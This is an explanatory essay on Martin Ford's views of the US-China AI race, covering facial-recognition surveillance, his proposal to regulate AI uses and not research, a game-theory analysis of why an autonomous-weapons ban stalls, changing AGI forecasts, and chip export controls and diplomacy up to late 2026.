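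The case shows why police want the technology, and why a person with no criminal record might object to being in the database. Ford told Gourley, who interviewed him for the website OODA Loop, that open societies need to discuss the trade-off between privacy and security. He would regulate particular uses of AI and leave research alone. Because the software is much the same everywhere, he distinguishes between societies by who decides how it is used, which is reasonable. Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in 2020 after a false match, and he sued. Under the 2024 settlement, they may no longer arrest anyone on a match alone, while a Uyghur flagged by the Xinjiang platform has no comparable remedy.

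Ford has less of an answer on the Western companies that supplied China before it became an exporter of surveillance technology. Geoffrey Cain's *The Rise of China's State Surveillance Machinery*, in Literary Hub, includes a Microsoft advance in facial recognition alongside China's 2015 security law. The Associated Press went much further in September 2025, reporting from leaked documents that American companies had to a large degree designed and built China's surveillance state. It reported that IBM, Dell and others had sold or marketed technology to Chinese police, and that the software behind the Xinjiang platform drew on an IBM product. The companies said they had followed the law.

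Ford's distinction also depends on democracies making rules, and their record is mixed. The European Union has gone furthest. Since February 2025, its AI Act has banned building face databases by indiscriminately scraping the internet, as Clearview did. It also bans police from using live facial recognition in public places, except to find missing people and victims of certain crimes, prevent an imminent attack, or locate suspects in serious cases. Police may still use facial recognition on recorded video under looser conditions. The bans do not stop European companies from selling such systems abroad.

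China also limits facial recognition, though its rules protect people from shops and landlords much more than from the police. Since June 2025, companies may not make facial recognition the only way to verify someone's identity if another method would work, and nobody may install it in hotel rooms or public toilets.

The United States has no general federal law on facial recognition, only varying state and city rules. The Washington Post reported in May 2025 that New Orleans police had received live alerts from a private camera network for two years, despite a local ordinance meant to restrict such use. Since 2025, federal immigration agents have also used an app, Mobile Fortify, that identifies people from a phone photograph. In January 2026, Illinois and Chicago sued over its use. That month, the news site 404 Media reported that the app had given two different names for the same detained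 woman, both wrong.

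## Does Ford see a race, and what policies does he draw from it?

Ford sees a race, and in 2021 he thought it was speeding up progress. When FUTURES Podcast host Luke Robert Mason asked him how battles over talent and funding affect AI, Ford described competition at two levels. Google, Facebook and Amazon compete for researchers and for business customers who rent their computing power. The West and China compete "on another scale", which also drives the field forward. He said the West "can't afford to fall behind China" in applying AI because it has military as well as commercial uses.

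Ford did not say how far behind would be too far. A one-year lag in translation software loses a country some sales, but the same lag in air defences might lose it a war. Armed forces often take many years to adopt a new technology, though, so a short lead in research may never become a military advantage.

According to The Irish Times, *Rule of the Robots* has a large section on what Ford views as an AI arms race between China and the West. When Mason brought up an arms race with Russia or China fought through attacks on infrastructure, Ford warned that hackers have more targets as companies connect more devices and let more systems run without human oversight. He said it was inevitable that attackers and defenders would both use AI and keep responding to each other, much as the makers of computer viruses and antivirus software do.

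### Invest more, regulate uses, leave research alone

Ford wants more investment in AI and a new agency to regulate its applications, modeled on the American agencies that approve medicines and oversee aircraft. He told The Irish Times that specialist authorities should regulate AI, as they do financial markets, rather than politicians in Congress. In an interview with OODA Loop, he gave self-driving cars and weapons as examples of what government should regulate.

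Ford opposes limits on AI research for reasons unrelated to China. He said on the podcast that AI will be indispensable for dealing with climate change, pandemics and poverty, and that people therefore shouldn't hold the field back.

The line between research and applications was easier to draw in 2021. An agency could test for racial bias in software that screens job applicants without regulating the research behind it. That separation is harder with a large language model, because one model can write letters, give medical advice and look for security flaws in software. The agency would have to examine thousands of separate uses or test the model itself before release, and the second option comes close to regulating research.

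The book's chapter on China seems to present a dilemma more than a set of policies. The dilemma, which Brian Clegg noted, concerns AI workers who refuse projects on political grounds. The best-known refusal came in 2018, when thousands of Google employees protested against a Pentagon contract to analyse drone video and the company decided not to renew it. Chinese engineers have much less freedom to protest, so such refusals mainly restrain the United States. Yet if the US government forced engineers to do military work, it would erode some of the difference between the two systems that Ford wants to protect.

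### Why a ban on autonomous weapons stalls

A fully autonomous weapon selects and attacks people without a human authorising the attack. In *Architects of Intelligence*, Ford noted that more than 160 AI companies and 2,400 researchers had signed a pledge in July 2018 never to develop such weapons. On the podcast, however, he said that a United Nations initiative to ban them had made little progress because the United States, Russia and China all refused to support it. Each fears that an adversary will sign, develop the weapons in secret and gain an advantage.

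A small table with invented numbers, not taken from Ford, shows the logic. Countries A and B have both signed a ban, and each decides privately whether to obey it. A higher number means a better result for that country.

| | B keeps the ban | B secretly develops |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps the ban** | A 3, B 3 | A 1, B 4 |
| **A secretly develops** | A 4, B 1 | A 2, B 2 |

If B keeps the ban, A gets 4 by cheating and 3 by complying. If B cheats, A gets 2 by cheating and 1 by complying. So A does better by cheating whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both therefore cheat and get 2, although each would have got 3 if both had complied. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

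Inspection can change the result. Suppose B complies at first, but has a probability q of catching A in time and then develops the weapons too, which leaves A with 2 instead of 4. A's average result from cheating is then

4 × (1 − q) + 2 × q = 4 − 2q

which is less than the 3 it gets by complying once q is above one half. With these numbers, a ban can hold if each country expects to catch the other more often than not.

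Ford told The Irish Times that competition and mistrust between the major countries made at least the development of autonomous weapons "a near certainty". His pessimism is most convincing on this subject because these weapons are so hard to inspect. A satellite can photograph a missile silo, but a drone that needs a human's permission to fire can look exactly like one that doesn't, and a software update may remove the need for permission.

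Ford treats the United States, China and Russia as a little too alike. In April 2018 China said it would support a ban on using fully autonomous weapons, though not on developing them, and it defined them so narrowly that the ban would have covered very little. In December 2023 the United States voted for a mild UN General Assembly resolution that asked for a report on the subject, while China abstained and Russia voted against it. But none of the three has accepted a binding ban, so Ford's conclusion stands.

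In *Architects of Intelligence*, Ford had asked Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, about the problem of countries cheating on a ban. Bengio answered that countries could build defensive weapons that destroy killer robots without killing people, which might help stop the race. Good defences would make it less dangerous to keep to a ban when the other side breaks it, and would make cheating less rewarding. But a system that can shoot down a swarm of drones needs much of the same fast targeting software as the swarm, and a rival might not believe that it is only for defence.

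The table also leaves out non-state actors. Ford worries that small groups could modify commercial drones, and a treaty between Washington and Beijing would not bind them. The treaty might still help by making the most capable parts harder to buy.

### Would cheating also defeat global standards?

Ford said that "in the ideal world" there would be global standards for AI. His best example was the weapons ban, which has stalled, and his hope for global standards would be unrealistic if they all stalled the same way. He concluded that regulation would probably have to start at the national level.

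Most of them don't. Letting employers use a biased hiring program gives a country no military advantage and mainly harms its own citizens. Companies that want to sell abroad often have to meet the buyer's rules anyway, as aircraft makers do. In terms of the table, cheating on such a standard might bring 2 instead of 4 if the other country complies, and 0 instead of 2 if the other country cheats. Complying still brings 3 or 1, so each country would do better by complying whatever the other did, and neither would need to trust the other.

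A limit on how powerful a model anyone may train would be much more like the weapons ban. Breaking it could bring a large commercial or military gain, and a government might hide the work in an ordinary data centre. Ford avoids this problem by opposing limits on research, so his position is consistent. But his position does little to address the worry that building the model is the most dangerous step, which has become more pressing as expectations about AGI have changed.

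### From "decades" to five years

The race Ford described in 2021 was over narrow AI. He said on the podcast that AGI was at least decades away and machines far smarter than people might be 50 or 100 years off. He thought it was wrong to give such distant dangers too much attention when nearer ones needed it.

His forecast rested partly on his view that the main source of recent progress, training ever larger neural networks on ever more data and faster computers, was beginning to falter. He made this argument in an excerpt from *Rule of the Robots* that IEEE Spectrum published. He cited an OpenAI analysis in which the computing used by leading projects doubled about every 3.4 months, which is more than elevenfold a year. He also quoted Jerome Pesenti, then head of AI at Facebook, who said that a top experiment might cost seven figures but could not go to nine or ten because nobody could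 afford it. Ford described a program that had mastered the Atari game Breakout but failed when researchers moved the paddle up by a few pixels. He thought more computing was very unlikely to fix this, and that giving machines a more human-like grasp of the world would take more fundamental innovations.

The cost limit did not hold for long. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in 2023 that training GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million. In *AI Is Coming for All of Our Jobs*, an excerpt from the 2026 edition of *Rise of the Robots* that In These Times published that August, Ford cites an estimate that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft invested $410 billion in 2025 alone.

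He also writes there that many top experts believe the industry might achieve AGI within roughly five years. He doesn't adopt the forecast himself, and he notes that other experts are far more sceptical and that progress may level off until somebody makes a breakthrough in a new area. As in 2015, his argument about jobs doesn't depend on who is right.

The competitors in this article are all American companies: OpenAI, Alphabet, Anthropic, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI. Ford doesn't mention China or any Chinese company. Researchers and investors follow public rankings of the five companies' models, and Ford thinks this has pushed spending up further. Mark Zuckerberg, reportedly panicked that Meta was falling behind, offered up to $100 million to some of OpenAI's leading employees and lured away at least three researchers. The companies will eventually have to earn a return on this spending, and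 Ford expects them to seek it by automating their customers' jobs.

That fits most of what he has said in public recently. In *A new edition of "Rise of the Robots" will be available*, Ford says the update covers generative AI, robotics and the future of the economy and jobs. The episode notes for his 2025 conversation on On with Kara Swisher list employment, robots, basic income and a "digital dividend", and those for the Breaking Math Podcast in June 2026 list similar topics. In *Początek końca kapitalizmu* (2026), an interview with the Polish newspaper Puls Biznesu, he returns to his old argument about lost customers and warns that this could be "the beginning of the end of capitalism". FinanzNachrichten.de summarises an August 2026 interview with him about why AI won't take most jobs until models can learn while doing them.

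Ford has said little about China lately, and his 2021 remarks are still his clearest statement on the race. This doesn't show that he no longer worries about it, because these interviews promote a book about jobs and interviewers ask about the book. But if he thought the contest with China would decide the future of AI, he would probably have discussed it in his article about an AI race.

### Is it really a race?

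The political scientist Graham Allison and Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, made a much stronger case for a national race in a 2020 paper for Harvard's Belfer Center. They argued that China's size, data collection and national determination had let it close the gap with American companies over ten years. They said it would overtake the United States in the next ten unless Americans recognised the challenge and mobilised a national effort. That condition makes the forecast hard to test, because an American lead in 2030 could mean either that the warning worked or that there was never much danger.

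Critics dispute different parts of this view. The researcher Heather Roff argues that countries competing to develop and use a technology across their whole economies are not in an arms race, and that military language could lead governments to adopt policies that make a real conflict more likely (summarised in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2019). Chris Demchak, who studies conflict in cyberspace, agrees that AI competition isn't an arms race in itself, but sees a threat in a rising authoritarian China that wants technological supremacy.

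Paul Scharre, who writes about military AI, told Luisa Rodriguez that AI accounts for roughly 1 percent of the US defence budget, and that the real contest is over which country's armed forces can learn to use the technology. One percent of that budget is around $9 billion. The four companies in Ford's article spent about 45 times as much in 2025, which suggests that commercial rivalry drives most of the investment. Scharre does agree with Ford that a total ban on autonomous weapons is unlikely.

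In CFR's *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*, Graylin, a technology executive, attacks the argument people most often draw from the race, that America must run as fast as possible because China won't slow down if America does. He calls this "complete BS". He is right that the argument needs evidence about China, because a rival racing only out of fear might slow down if the other side did. But his dismissal doesn't show that China would slow down.

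American companies have also cited the race when lobbying. When Zuckerberg testified to the US Senate in April 2018, a photographer captured his notes, which included the talking point that breaking up American technology companies would strengthen Chinese ones. In March 2025 OpenAI asked the White House to override state AI laws and protect the right to train models on copyrighted material, warning that without this right the race would effectively be over. Schmidt had investments in AI companies while he led a national commission, from 2018 to 2021, that urged the government to spend far more on AI. The warnings may still be true, but many people who talk about a race would profit from the policies they recommend, so their estimates of the danger deserve extra scrutiny.

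Ford is closer to Allison and Schmidt than to Graylin. He accepts that there is a race and that losing it would be serious, but he doesn't predict when China might take the lead or use China as a reason to avoid regulation. He wants a strong regulator as well as faster progress, while companies such as OpenAI have cited China in asking for fewer rules. Ford applies the claim that others won't hold back only to weapons, where it is easiest to defend, while Graylin rejects it for AI in general.

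### Chips, export controls and talks

The US government has gone well beyond Ford's 2021 advice. He wanted the United States to speed up, but the chip controls are meant to slow China down. The controls also depend on the idea he doubted, that more computing will keep producing better AI. If progress had stalled where he expected, they would have been much less important.

The US government has not applied its export controls consistently. In April 2025 it required a licence for sales to China of Nvidia's H20, a chip the company had weakened for the Chinese market. That August it let sales resume in return for 15 percent of the revenue. In December 2025 President Trump said he would let approved Chinese customers buy the much more powerful H200, with the government taking 25 percent. The two interests that Ford named conflict here. Selling chips helps an American company stay ahead commercially,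 but the same chips can help China's armed forces, and the principle "don't fall behind" doesn't settle which interest should come first.

The agency Ford hoped for does not exist in the United States. The investment has arrived, mostly from private companies.

On 16 October 2026, China proposed its own restrictions on exports of 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The draft covers the deployment of restricted models overseas, but not foreigners' use of Chinese AI through websites and apps. It exempts technology that is already public through open-source releases or papers. The commerce ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse. Ford feared in 2021 that China would spread its AI too widely.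 Beijing evidently also sees a risk in giving away too much, so it must think it has technology worth guarding.

Trump and Xi Jinping also discussed AI in Shenzhen that November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America found no such agreement in any written statement after the talks. Even a written agreement would have the same weakness as the weapons ban, since neither side could easily check whether humans were really making the decisions.

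In September, after an earlier summit, the United States announced a more modest step, a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for AI incidents, according to Axios. This looks easier to keep because a government can use the channel to explain that a drone has malfunctioned without giving up any weapons, and both sides benefit if neither mistakes an accident for an attack.
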